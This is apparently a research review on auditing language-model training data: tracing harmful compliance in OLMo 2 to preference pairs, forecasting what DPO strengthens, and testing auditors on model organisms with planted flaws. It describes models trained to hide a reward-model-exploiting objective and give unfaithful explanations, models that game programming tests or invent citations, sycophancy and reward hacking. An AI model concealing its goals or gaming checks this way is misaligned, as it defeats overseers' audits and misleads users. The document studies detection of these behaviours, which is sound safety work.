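Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, traced compliance with harmful requests in OLMo 2 7B, whose preference data contains 378,341 pairs. This behaviour is a safety failure rather than a way of misleading anyone, but the method should apply to any behaviour that changes during preference tuning. After SFT, the model refused to suggest something harmful to yell at one's parents, whether or not the request ended with "(no more than 50 words)". After DPO, it still refused the plain request but sometimes complied when the prompt included a harmless formatting instruction.

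The method uses activations, the numbers that each layer of a model computes as it processes text. Many high-level properties of an answer, such as whether it refuses, correspond roughly to directions in the space of these numbers. For a prompt $p$, let $r_0$ be the answer of the SFT checkpoint and $r_1$ the answer of the DPO checkpoint. Xiao and Aranguri feed both answers through the SFT checkpoint, average the activations at one layer over the tokens of each answer, and subtract:

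$$v_{\text{behaviour}} = \bar{a}(p, r_1) - \bar{a}(p, r_0)$$

Because both answers go through the same checkpoint, the difference reflects the two texts and not the change in the model's weights.

A vector from a single prompt is noisy, so they averaged over many prompts. They had xAI's Grok 4.1 write 8,000 harmful prompts and sampled 100 answers to each from both checkpoints, with and without a formatting instruction. They kept the 150 prompts that drew harmful answers only from the DPO checkpoint and only when the instruction was present. To test the averaged vector, they added it to the SFT model's activations while the model answered. The rate of harmful answers to prompts with a formatting instruction rose from 0 to 29 percent, while answers to plain harmful requests hardly changed. The vector seems to represent this particular behaviour rather than harmfulness in general.

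Each training pair gets a vector in the same way, from its chosen answer $y_c$ and rejected answer $y_r$:

$$v_{\text{pair}} = \bar{a}(p, y_c) - \bar{a}(p, y_r)$$

The pair's score is the cosine similarity of the two vectors, which is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths:

$$\text{score} = \frac{v_{\text{behaviour}} \cdot v_{\text{pair}}}{\lVert v_{\text{behaviour}} \rVert \, \lVert v_{\text{pair}} \rVert}$$

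Suppose activations had only two numbers and the behaviour vector were (3, 4). A pair with the vector (6, 8) would score 1, because training on it pushes the model in the behaviour's direction. A pair with (4, −3) would score 0, and one with (−3, −4) would score −1. The score ignores length, so a pair with (0.3, 0.4) would also score 1, even though its two answers barely differ.

Most of the top-ranked pairs were answers to harmful requests, where the chosen answer complied and the rejected one refused. In one pair, the user asks for a medieval-sounding insult to someone called "tobi"; the chosen answer supplies it and the rejected one declines. GPT-4o had rated the answers. If it rated them on the same four aspects as in Tülu 3, none of which is about safety, refusals earned no credit.

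### What removing the pairs did

A high rank doesn't prove that a training pair causes the behaviour, so Xiao and Aranguri repeated the DPO stage on modified data. They tested each new model on 120 real user prompts that combine a harmful request with a formatting instruction, sampling 100 answers per prompt. None of these prompts were among the 150 used to compute the vector. They also compared their ranking with random selection, a method based on gradients (the changes to the weights that training on each pair would make), and a language model that rated how much more toxic the chosen answer was than the rejected one. The model trained with the official recipe gave harmful answers 7.63 percent of the time.

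| How the pairs were ranked | 3,000 removed | 12,000 removed | 30,000 removed | Labels switched on 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 6.78% | 8.18% | 6.67% | 4.96% |
| Gradients | 3.75% | 3.10% | 5.78% | 2.51% |
| Activation vectors | 5.13% | 3.30% | 2.86% | 1.66% |
| Toxicity ratings | 3.48% | 3.90% | 3.61% | 3.73% |

With the paper's own ranking, removing 30,000 pairs (8 percent of the data) cut the rate by 63 percent, and switching the chosen and rejected labels on those pairs cut it by 78 percent. Some of the second reduction is not due to attribution, since switching the labels on 30,000 random pairs also cut the rate by 35 percent. Switching also lowered scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 72.5 to between 68 and 70 under all four rankings, while removal left them roughly unchanged.

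The three removals in the random row gave rates between 6.67 and 8.18 percent, so a one-point gap between two retrained models may be noise. The drop to 2.86 percent is well outside that range.

Removing 3,000 pairs chosen by their toxicity ratings, less than 1 percent of the data, more than halved the rate, and removing ten times as many did no better. A small group of pairs therefore accounts for about half of this behaviour, and a language model can find them by reading. The activation method did better on larger removals and cost about $30 to rank the whole dataset, compared with $320 for gradients and $500 for the ratings.

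Xiao and Aranguri also checked which models wrote the suspicious answers. Of the chosen answers by InternLM 2.5 20B, 1.87 percent were among the top 3,000 pairs, against an average of 0.79 percent. Removing every pair that involved one of the four most over-represented models lowered the rate to 2.33 percent. When they instead picked the four models using a variant of the ranking that scores each pair by its best match to any of the 150 separate vectors, the rate fell to 1.17 percent, an 85 percent reduction. This was a much larger change to the data, because those four models wrote the chosen answer in about a quarter of all pairs. A fair control would have removed four models at random. Still, like the teacher-swap experiments, the result suggests that an auditor should look at which models wrote the answers as well as at what the answers contain.

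Xiao and Aranguri found the behaviour without searching for it specifically. They took the change in the model's answer to each of several hundred real user prompts, computed its similarity to each of several hundred training pairs, and grouped prompts and pairs with similar scores. One group showed the model learning to put titles in bold, another showed it giving longer replies to "hello", and a third contained the harmful requests. On OLMo 3 7B, the technique found role-play prompts that produced harmful answers 39.3 percent of the time after SFT and 70.0 percent after DPO. A person still has to read each group and decide whether it matters, but this kind of search can find misleading behaviour that no existing test covers.

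### Forecasting what preference tuning will strengthen

Attribution is done after training has changed the model. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the changes from the preference data alone. The team, from Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, used Dolci, the dataset collection behind OLMo 3's post-training.

They use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at any moment. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one recognisable concept, such as a refusal or a table. The team runs both answers of every preference pair through the model and groups features that tend to appear together. They also group the pairs by the concepts in their answers, regardless of which answer contains which concept.

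Within a group of pairs, the team then measures which side each concept favours. A feature scores +1 for a pair if it appears only in the chosen answer, −1 if it appears only in the rejected answer, and 0 otherwise. Let $u$ be the average over the features of one concept. The forecast for that concept in a group $B$ of pairs is

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_{\text{pairs in } B}[u] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{pairs outside } B}[u].$$

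Suppose that in 50 percent of pairs about travel, only the chosen answer contains links, and in 10 percent, only the rejected answer does. The average of $u$ is then 0.4. If it is 0.1 in the rest of the data, $\Delta$ is 0.3, and the forecast is that training will make the model add links when it writes about travel. Subtracting the average for the rest of the data matters because chosen answers are often longer and so contain more of almost everything.

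To test the forecasts, Bhalla and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on OLMo 3's SFT data and then on its preference pairs. They sampled answers from before and after DPO and measured how much each group of features had changed. The observed changes had a close linear relationship with the predicted ones, which accounted for about 90 percent of the variation between feature groups ($R^2$ = 0.9). A second version, which makes separate forecasts for particular kinds of prompt, reached an $R^2$ of 0.58. Many of those kinds make up only about 0.1 percent of the data, which the team argues is often too little to change the model noticeably.

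The test prompts came from the preference dataset, and the same autoencoder measured both the predicted and the observed changes. The comparison therefore leaves out any behaviour that appears only on prompts unlike those in the dataset, or that no feature represents, so an $R^2$ of 0.9 does not mean that the method predicts nine out of ten behaviours. This omission is serious for sycophantic agreement, because almost no prompt in the dataset contains a user's objection.

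### Sycophancy and invented links in OLMo's data

The forecasts led the team to two habits that bear on honesty. When users asked for resources on sensitive topics, the DPO model supplied many more links than the SFT model, and the team found on inspection that nearly all were invented. This is close to a textbook incentive for dishonesty. An invented link gives the reader the false impression that a source exists, when the model could have named the kind of organisation to look for.

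The other habit is flattering users who ask pseudo-profound or nonsensical physics questions. Goodfire's own summary of the research, *Predictive Data Debugging*, reports that the team expected DPO to make the model more sycophantic overall and was surprised to find almost no change. Sycophancy did rise on these physics questions, where the DPO model praised the user and the SFT model had answered neutrally. The praise is misleading only if it implies that the user's idea has merit.

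The finding of almost no overall change seems to contradict the retraining study, in which OLMo 3's sycophantic agreement more than doubled after DPO on the same preference data. The base model is unlikely to explain the difference, because Blank and colleagues found a similar rise when they trained Tülu 3 8B, which is also built on Llama 3.1 8B, on OLMo 3's pairs. A better explanation is that the studies used different tests. Bhalla and colleagues used published sycophancy benchmarks, on which the SFT model already scored high, while Blank and colleagues measured how often a model drops a correct answer after an objection. If the tests explain the difference, both the forecast and the benchmarks missed a large change in one form of sycophancy, and an auditor who relied on them would have wrongly concluded that the dataset doesn't increase it.

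The team could not always fix the problems it knew about. One remedy replaces the reward $r$ with $r - \lambda s$, where $s$ measures how strongly an answer expresses the unwanted concept and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. For physics flattery and invented links, the best remedy the team tried lowered the average, but only the reduction in links was statistically reliable, and some invented links remained. On the general sycophancy benchmarks, raising $\lambda$ brought the model back to about its SFT level, but raising it past a certain point only damaged other abilities.

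Goodfire is building these techniques into a product called Silico, so it has a commercial interest in the result. But the preference data is public, and anyone with a suitable autoencoder could repeat the forecast.

### Forecasting changes in values

Another group of researchers tried to forecast more broadly how training changes the values a model expresses. They tested OLMo 3 7B Instruct after each stage on nearly 44,000 questions that each set two values against each other, and ranked 265 values by how often the model favoured them. The second round of SFT and DPO changed the ranking most. SFT moved values associated with caution up, and DPO moved them down again. Reinforcement learning changed little.

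For the forecast, the researchers averaged the difference between chosen and rejected answers over a whole dataset and measured how well this average lined up with a direction for each value. The predicted ranking of changes usually correlated positively with the actual ranking. But many values rise and fall with the model's general tendency to refuse, so a method that predicted only whether refusals would become more or less common could do well. They call their results somewhat inconclusive.

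One of their failures shows a weakness in any forecast based only on comparing chosen and rejected answers. In a public harmlessness dataset, the chosen answers were safer than the rejected ones, so the forecast was that training would make OLMo safer. Instead, OLMo became less safe, because the chosen answers were still much less safe than what it would have written by itself. An honesty dataset could fail in the same way if its chosen answers were more candid than the rejected ones but less candid than the model's own.

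### Filtering that did no better than chance

In July 2026, Rosser and Lee expected attribution to work on SFT data as well. They chose seven behaviours that seemed to appear in OLMo 3 7B during SFT, including bold formatting, presenting both sides, a liberal lean, telling users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests. They ranked about 25,000 training examples with four kinds of method, including a gradient method, a variant of the activation method and a language-model judge. Then they removed the top 10 or 25 percent, retrained, and compared the result with removing examples at random.

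For nearly every behaviour, targeted removal was no better than random removal. For example, only about 50 of the 25,000 examples (0.2 percent) contain the word "valid" together with a word like "feelings" or "concern", and removing 2,500 examples chosen to target this wording did not make the model use it any less. The exception was refusal, where the judge and a probe both found examples whose removal reduced it.

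The methods did work when Rosser and Lee planted a cause. Training on a mix of 6,000 examples of reckless financial advice and 6,000 harmless conversations produced a model that gave misaligned answers to 18.7 percent of unrelated questions. Removing half of the data at random lowered this rate to 13.9 percent. When the methods chose the same number of examples to remove, the rate was 12.2 percent with the gradient method, 6.1 percent with activations and 2.7 percent with the probe. The judge identified 97 percent of the financial examples, and removing the examples it selected lowered the rate to zero. These results rule out a simple programming error as the reason for the other failures. But the planted examples made up half of the data and shared an obvious topic, so this success is weak evidence that the methods can find a subtle cause in a varied dataset.

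The training was also much lighter than Ai2's. Each run used a 1 percent sample of the SFT data and LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones frozen. A judge rated 49 percent of the shortened version's responses usable as an assistant's answers, compared with 98 percent for the published SFT model and 14.5 percent for the model before SFT. Much of what the researchers measured may therefore be the model learning to act as an assistant at all. Removing one set of examples appeared to reduce references to ethical frameworks, but that run had failed to turn the base model into an assistant. In a full run, the model has more opportunity to learn specific habits, and filtering might work better on those.

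Blank and colleagues studied sycophantic agreement, which clearly arose in their full-size DPO runs. They built a vector for it, ranked OLMo 3's preference pairs with Xiao and Aranguri's method, and removed up to 60,000 of the roughly 260,000 pairs. The retrained models were about as sycophantic as before.

Their method differed from the original because they ran the DPO model's answers through the DPO checkpoint and the SFT model's answers through the SFT checkpoint. Their vector therefore mixes differences between the answers with differences between the checkpoints. Xiao and Aranguri had tried this version and found it weaker. Adding its vector to the SFT model raised harmful compliance to 19 percent, compared with 29 percent for the version that uses one checkpoint. A somewhat worse vector might explain a smaller effect, but it probably doesn't explain why they found none.

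Blank and colleagues also tried a different selection method, which does not use activations. It asks how much more likely an answer becomes when the model receives an instruction $z$ to behave sycophantically:

$$\delta(y) = \log \pi(y \mid x, z) - \log \pi(y \mid x)$$

A pair ranks high if $\delta(y_c) - \delta(y_r)$ is large for its length. With OLMo 3's own training settings, a model trained on the top 25,000 delta-learning pairs was as sycophantic as one trained on 25,000 random ones. With the settings from the paper that introduced the selection method, the selected pairs raised sycophancy by less than three percentage points. On an older Tülu preference dataset, which Ai2 did not build with delta learning, the same method did select pairs that made a model more sycophantic.

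### Whether spread-out causes explain the failures

Blank and colleagues conclude that sycophantic agreement has a diffuse cause, with a very large number of pairs each contributing a little. Attribution would then work only when a few examples cause a behaviour. This argument can easily become circular, because the failed filtering that diffuseness is meant to explain is also the main evidence for it. It needs support from experiments that don't depend on the attribution ranking.

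Rosser and Lee have evidence that identifiable training examples can produce refusal. When they trained the model only on coding problems, it did not learn to refuse. When they added the top quarter of examples as ranked by the judge or the probe, refusal came back. The compliance problem in OLMo 2 looks similar, given how much of it disappeared with 3,000 pairs.

The removal test could hardly have detected a cause of sycophantic agreement unless it was concentrated in a small set of pairs, so the evidence is weaker than it first appears. Even if all 60,000 removed pairs had come from the delta-learning half, 65,000 would have remained, and a random sample of 50,000 had been enough to more than double the SFT model's rate. The test therefore rules out a small set of responsible pairs, provided that the ranking would have found them, but it could have missed a moderately uneven distribution.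 The steady rise with larger random samples doesn't show how concentrated the cause is either, because a random tenth of the data contains about a tenth of the responsible pairs, whether there are 500 of them or 100,000.

The comparison of selected and random sets of 25,000 pairs is more convincing because the rate is still rising at that size, so a better selection should make a visible difference. A test without any ranking would be better still. An auditor could split the delta-learning pairs by subject and train separate models on mathematics, code and general chat. If each model became more likely to abandon correct answers, the cause would have to be something common to all the pairs.

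Rosser and Lee did this for SFT. Training only on code, or only on reasoning and science problems, produced most of their seven behaviours, including the liberal lean and the habit of presenting both sides. Coding problems contain little about politics, so they suggest that the model had already learned these habits as part of an assistant character, and that any chat-like training brings the character out. Diffuse teaching could in principle produce the same result. But in another experiment, they deleted every bold marker from the training data, and the share of answers with bold text did not fall. Neither concentrated nor diffuse teaching in the SFT data could explain that habit, so it must have come from earlier training.

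In OLMo 3, removing an example from the SFT set may well leave a copy of it in mid-training, because the mid-training mixture already included Tülu 3's data, from which Ai2 also built part of the SFT set. Bhalla and colleagues had the same difficulty with a strange genre of fan fiction. They filtered the examples out of the preference data, but DPO still made the model somewhat more likely to write it. They then found a much larger cluster of such examples in the SFT data.

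Filtering can fail for at least two reasons: the signal is spread over the whole dataset, or the model brought the habit from an earlier stage. Checkpoints can help distinguish them. Rosser and Lee cut off the SFT model's answers just before a behaviour appeared and had the model from the earlier stage continue from there. For most behaviours, the earlier model continued in the same way, which suggests that it already had the habit. Refusal and "your feelings are valid" seemed to be new. Yet only refusal responded to filtering, and neither reason explains well why the phrase did not. Filtering reduced the phrase somewhat more when they started from a checkpoint before mid-training, so the habit may have been partly in place before SFT.

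### What a successful attribution proves

If removing the top-ranked pairs weakens a behaviour much more than removing the same number at random, the auditor has shown that those pairs, as a group, caused part of the behaviour in this recipe. A ranking alone does not meet this standard for identifying a cause. Every ranking has a top, as the researchers who studied values point out, and it also has a bottom, where the examples push the model the other way. A high score does not explain why the examples at the top outweighed those at the bottom.

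The conclusion applies to the 30,000 pairs as a group. Many of them will be harmless and merely resemble the pairs that taught the behaviour, so an auditor has to read a pair before calling its label wrong. The remaining pairs also taught some of the behaviour, since OLMo 2 almost never complied after SFT but still complied 2.86 percent of the time after the best removal.

When auditing for honesty, the auditor must also show that the behaviour misleads. If removing a set of training pairs makes a model invent fewer links, the auditor should check that it now says it has no link to offer, and has not switched to inventing book titles.

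A failed attribution supports much weaker conclusions than a successful one. Before reporting that no particular examples caused the behaviour, the auditor should plant a cause of similar size and subtlety in the same dataset and confirm that the method finds it. Even then, the developer could not treat the dataset as safe, because both selection methods failed on OLMo 3's preference pairs and training on those pairs still made the model more sycophantic.

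## Testing auditors on models with a planted flaw

Researchers can plant a cause to test a whole audit as well as an attribution method. They deliberately train a flaw into a model, called a model organism, then give it to auditors who don't know what the flaw is and count how often they identify it. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) gives the usual reason for planting the flaw, which is that when a flaw arises by itself, researchers often don't know what an audit should find and can't easily control for other differences between models.

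### A model that hides its goal

The best-known test of this kind appears in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., March 2025). Four human teams investigated a model trained to exploit errors in reward models and to hide that it was doing so.

The training began with documents about an invented scientific finding. According to these documents, reward models across the industry give high scores to 52 strange habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, writing "31.0 days" for the length of July, or ending an answer with film recommendations. SFT and reinforcement learning then taught the model to adopt the habits and to conceal why it had them.

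Three of the four teams found the hidden objective, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) recount in *AuditBench*. The team that failed was the only one with neither the weights nor the training data, so the game has become a standard argument for giving auditors deep access. One failure is weak evidence for this, because that team may have been less skilled or less lucky. The other three teams had both kinds of access, so we also can't tell from the game which kind mattered more.

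The training data was also unusually revealing, because an auditor who noticed the chocolate could search the data for it and find a full explanation of the habit. OLMo 3's preference pairs contained no such explanation of its sycophancy. The game therefore shows that training data helps auditors when it describes the flaw, but gives little evidence about flaws the data doesn't describe.

### The public version

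Outsiders can't examine Anthropic's original model, but they can examine a replica that Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues built on Llama 3.3 70B and released with its training data (*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, 2025).

The team first trained Llama on the same invented documents, then used DPO. They sampled several answers to each prompt and scored each answer by how many of the habits relevant to the prompt it showed. They used the two highest-scoring answers as the chosen answers and the two lowest as the rejected ones. The team left five habits out of this stage, but DPO made the model show those five more often too. This suggests that the model was acting on what it had learned from the documents, not just copying the habits in its training pairs.

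A second round of DPO trained the model to hide its objective. Claude questioned the model in many ways, and the team built pairs in which the rejected answer revealed the objective and the chosen answer hid it. After this training, the model almost never admitted to the objective, even when the questioner already knew it.

In one exchange, the model had given a probability both as a percentage and as odds of 1 to 28, and the user asked why. Before the concealment training, the model replied that the habit came from errors in reward models. Afterwards, it called the odds "simply a way of expressing probabilities that I find helpful". The habit hardly misleads anyone, but the second reply is an unfaithful explanation, and the preference labels directly favoured it.

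Sheshadri and colleagues then tried two techniques from the original game. One has the model write the user's next message, and the other has it continue a text about an assistant that behaves strangely. Marks and colleagues had found that these revealed information about the reward-model errors in 1.2 and 11.4 percent of samples, respectively, but both almost always failed on the copy.

A sparse autoencoder did better. One of its features activated where the model added a film recommendation, a needless decimal or another of the habits, and also on the invented documents. Goodfire had trained this autoencoder on ordinary Llama, whereas the training data for the one in the original game also included the documents. An auditor might still have missed the clue, because in ordinary Llama the same feature responds mainly to chemistry and other technical text. The team ran no game with human auditors,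 so they don't know whether the autoencoder would have helped.

The release allows a better experiment with more teams, where some get only a chat window, others the weights, and others the training data. This would separate the kinds of access that the original game combined.

### Detection rates for automated auditors

Human teams are expensive and can't repeat a test once they know the answer. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues therefore used a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the auditor in AuditBench. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, each in four ways, which gave 56 models. Several of the behaviours are misleading by the definition used earlier. Some models defer to users who are wrong, others invent citations on AI safety, and others write programs that only return the expected test results and present them as complete solutions.

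The auditor chats with a model, sometimes using an extra tool, and then makes ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run succeeds if any of the ten is right. The team repeated this 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

| What the auditor had besides ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the model to continue, with a helper model writing many prompts | 58.0% |
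| User messages written by the model, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Forced opening words for the model's answers, with a helper | 51.6% |
| One of these three techniques without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Results from Petri, another automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Activations pushed towards honesty | 22.3% |

Pushing the activations towards honesty (last row) often made a model report faults it didn't have, and the auditor then wasted effort on them.

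The auditor's success also varied widely between behaviours, which the averages don't show. It recognised deference to users in 17 of 64 runs with chat alone and in 41 of 64 with Petri's results, which come from longer conversations, although Petri lowered the overall average. On the models that cheat on programming tests, a sparse autoencoder pointed to the format of competitive programming problems, but the auditor usually went on asking general questions about puzzles and code. AuditBench measures the harder task of working out what to test for, whereas an auditor who already suspects deference can test for it with little effort, as Blank and colleagues did.

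The auditor's success depended about as much on how the model had learned the flaw as on which tool the auditor used. Some models had learned their behaviour from documents that describe it, others from conversations that demonstrate it. The team then trained all of them to avoid confessing, using either SFT or KTO, a relative of DPO that learns from single answers marked good or bad. Averaged over all tools, the auditor succeeded in 51.3 percent of runs on the models trained with documents and SFT, but in only 22.2 percent on those trained with conversations and KTO. In the second group, no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Much of the best tool's lead came from the document-trained models, where it succeeded in more than 80 percent of runs. It asks a model to continue raw text, the form in which those models had learned about their flaw.

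*Introspection Adapters* (2026) presents a set of added weights that make a model describe what it has learned. It reports a score of 59 percent on AuditBench, against 53 percent for the next-best method. The current version of AuditBench reports 58 percent for its best tool, and the AuditBench team retrained some of the models after finding a bug. The two papers may therefore have tested different versions of the models, and a lead of one or six points means little until someone runs both methods on the same ones.

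These rates don't show how often the auditor would report a flaw in a sound model, because every AuditBench model has a planted flaw. Even a successful run can contain nine wrong guesses. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a design that could measure these false reports. It pairs each of five flawed models with a control trained on the same prompts but with good answers. One of the flawed models omits a danger that the user has mentioned, and another endorses faulty arguments, but both do so only when the instructions suggest that oversight is low.

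The other gap is that auditors don't have to find the cause of the behaviour. None of the 13 set-ups in AuditBench includes the training data, and a guess counts as correct if it names the behaviour, even if it doesn't identify the examples or labels that produced it. The benchmark therefore tests only the lowest of the levels of proof set out earlier.

### Planting a quirk inside OLMo's own training

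For both the AuditBench models and the public copy of the Marks model, researchers trained the flaw into a finished chat model. A real flaw arises during ordinary training, among hundreds of thousands of examples about other things. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested whether this difference affects how easily auditors can find a flaw. They needed a fully open recipe because they had to rerun one of the developer's own training stages.

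They worked mainly with OLMo 2 1B. For what they call integrated training, they started from the SFT checkpoint and repeated Ai2's DPO stage on its roughly 378,000 preference pairs, altering or adding a small share of pairs to teach a quirk.

| Quirk | Change to the preference data | Share of the data | Quirk rate in ordinary OLMo and in the integrated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| False facts about baking cakes | New pairs that differ only in one false fact | About 2.4% | 3.2% → 30.6% |
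| Preference for Italian food | Chosen answers rewritten to favour Italian dishes | About 1.2% | 3.0% → 11.5% |
| Mentions of submarines in military contexts | Pairs from another dataset, with submarines added to the chosen answers | 1.81% | 20.7% → 80.5% |

The flawed models were usually made by training OLMo further after DPO, on between about 200 and 13,500 examples. These were preference pairs, sample conversations or invented documents, each used with and without an equal amount of unrelated data. The training runs were adjusted so that all models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Otherwise, a tool might score better on one model only because its quirk was stronger.

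The auditing tools in this study read the model's activations while it processes text mostly or entirely unrelated to the quirk. An activation oracle is a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. The logit lens converts activations into the words they would predict. Steering amplifies a change in activations and adds it back into the model to see how its writing shifts. In the main tests, each tool worked on the difference between the quirky model and the checkpoint from before DPO.

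Integrated quirks were generally harder to find. With activation oracles, an investigator identified the quirk in 10.8 percent of attempts on the integrated models, compared with an average of 41.1 percent across all the trained models. The integrated version had the lowest or second-lowest score for every quirk with both oracles and steering, and this also held when the team repeated the work on Google's Gemma 3 1B. The contrast was largest for the submarine quirk under the logit lens, where related words received up to 69 percent of the predicted probability in a model trained afterwards on conversations, but only 3 percent in the integrated one.

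The Italian food quirk is the exception, because the logit lens gave its integrated version the highest score. That score is weak evidence against the general pattern, since it comes from a middle layer where the paper's own check found that readings for this quirk don't rise above noise.

Another part of the study shows that adding a flaw late in training does not by itself make it easy to find. Szablewski and colleagues had their quirky models write answers and trained a different base model on them, so that OLMo learned from Gemma and Gemma from OLMo. These students also acquired their quirk after ordinary training had ended, yet the oracles succeeded on only 16.3 percent of attempts, and on 6.0 percent when the teacher had learned its quirk from preference pairs added after DPO. The team suggests that the texts researchers write to plant a quirk have an unnatural style that leaves a trace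 in the model, whereas a student learns from another model's ordinary answers.

Diluting the quirk with unrelated data also did not reliably hide it. In eight comparisons on OLMo using activation oracles, the quirk became harder to find in two, became easier to find in two, and stayed about the same in four.

Planting a flaw can also damage the model. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, argue that a model organism should keep its general abilities and natural way of writing as well as show the flaw. They re-examined 19 of the Lottery models and found that the logit lens worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge (correlation 0.76). Models that are realistic in this sense are therefore easier to read, although models that are realistic in where they picked up their quirk are usually harder to read. The 19 models cover three quirks,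 some more readable than others, so part of the correlation may come from the quirks themselves.

An audit tool that scores well on flaws added after ordinary training may not do as well on flaws that arise during it. This applies most directly to tools that read activations, which are the kind the study tested. The strongest tools in AuditBench look only at a model's output, but their success also depended heavily on how the flaw had entered the model. The study's tools also relied on the earlier checkpoint, and without it the 69 percent for submarines fell to about 0.001 percent. Ai2 publishes that checkpoint, but an auditor of someone else's finished model may have nothing to compare it with.

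The study is limited by its very small models, mostly harmless quirks, and integrated versions that alter only the DPO stage. The team repeated training with different data orders only for the cake quirk, which was hard to find in most versions anyway. Nobody has yet planted a tendency to mislead users inside the full preference training of a larger OLMo model and given the resulting model to auditors.

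### Planted and unplanned flaws

The main advantage of planting a flaw is that testers know what the auditor should find. Their list of flaws may be incomplete, though. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues point out that their models keep whatever quirks Llama already had, so an auditor can report a real problem and have it marked wrong.

Even the integrated quirks are more conspicuous than some real flaws. Anyone who read the altered data would find thousands of chosen answers that recommend Italian dishes. OLMo 3's training data has no comparable examples of sycophantic agreement, so an auditing method could do well on every planted quirk described here and still miss that flaw.

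For one of its models, *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* uses training conversations in which users always give correct answers and the model confirms them. It then tests whether the model also confirms wrong answers. Nothing in the training data is false, so an auditor who checks each example for accuracy will find no fault.

Unplanned flaws are realistic, but their causes can be disputed. Retraining experiments linked OLMo 3's sycophancy to its teachers and OLMo 2's compliance with harmful requests to a group of preference pairs, though neither experiment fully explained the flaw. If an auditor gave a different explanation, nobody could confidently judge whether it was right.

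The bug in AuditBench is a rare case in which researchers found an unplanned flaw and established its cause. While checking 11,060 audit transcripts, the team noticed that some models kept writing after their own answer and invented the user's reply. This happened in about a fifth of the transcripts, almost all from models trained with KTO. In the KTO data, an average of 11.2 percent of the training pairs had a user's message where the assistant's answer should have been. After the team corrected the data and retrained the models, the rate in the worst-affected model fell from 66.3 to 0.6 percent on a set of test prompts, and the remaining cases were false alarms. The case was easy by the standards of honesty audits, because the fault was obvious in both the output and the data.

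Researchers could also test whether auditors can find causes. The Lottery team has released its training data, so researchers could give an attribution method the Italian food model and its whole preference dataset, in which about 4,500 pairs carry the quirk. A random ranking would place about 54 of those pairs in its top 4,500, and a useful method should place far more there.

A harder test could use two versions of OLMo 3's Qwen pairs, one with the original labels and one with the labels swapped. An auditor would receive both datasets and predict which one produces the sycophantic model. The answer is already known from retraining, and the auditor couldn't find it by looking for planted examples, because nobody wrote the data to plant a flaw.

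## Which findings carry over to frontier models

When Ai2 built about half of OLMo 3's preference pairs from two Qwen models, the trained model became more likely to abandon correct answers. An auditor might make five claims about which part of this finding carries over to a model such as ChatGPT or Claude, and they need different evidence.

| Claim | In the case of sycophantic agreement | Evidence that would support it |
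|---|---|---|
| The effect can occur | Ordinary training can make a frontier model more sycophantic by accident | One well-documented case |
| The mechanism is the same | The contrast between two teachers causes it | Retraining a frontier model with different teachers |
| The direction is the same | Such pairs raise the rate and do not lower it | The same sign across model families, sizes and starting points |
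| The size is similar | The rate more than doubles | A steady trend over several model sizes |
| The audit method works | Comparing checkpoints and retraining would find the cause | The method finding a cause in a private pipeline that the developer can confirm |

The claim about the audit method doesn't depend on the other claims. The method could work on a private pipeline even if the cause it finds there is unrelated to delta learning.

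### Sycophancy in GPT-4o

The best evidence that the effect can occur in frontier models comes from OpenAI. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt two days later and began to restore the previous version on 28 April.

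OpenAI first trains its models with SFT on answers written by people or existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning with several reward signals, which measure whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it. The April update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, changed memory, and included fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users' votes probably added to the problem, because users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them.

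Changes that are harmless on their own can be harmful together. To take an invented example, suppose the main reward scores an honest answer 0.3 points higher than a flattering one, and two new signals each score the flattering answer 0.2 points higher. The honest answer still scores 0.1 points higher overall if only one signal is added, but adding both puts the flattering answer 0.1 points ahead, and training then pushes the model towards it.

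OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. The automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy, and it went with the users' reactions. Those reactions were a poor check for sycophancy because one of the new rewards had trained the model to get good reactions from users.

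By the levels of proof set out earlier, this account does not show which component was responsible. Restoring the old version removed the behaviour, which ties it to the update as a whole, but OpenAI does not describe retraining the model without the thumbs signal. In an earlier, shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and called the model's answers "overly supportive but disingenuous".

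That establishes that a frontier developer's ordinary training can make a model insincerely agreeable without anyone intending it, but it provides little evidence about the mechanism in OLMo 3. User votes are a different signal from a contrast between two teachers, and OpenAI's description of its training doesn't mention preference pairs of that kind. The behaviours also overlap only partly, since the complaints about GPT-4o concerned flattery and emotional validation, while the OLMo experiments counted how often a model gave up a correct answer to an exam question.

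### Reward hacking at Anthropic and in open models

Showing how training causes a behavior requires experiments on the training itself, which frontier developers seldom publish. An important exception is *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), in which MacDiarmid and colleagues trained models in coding environments from Anthropic's production training.

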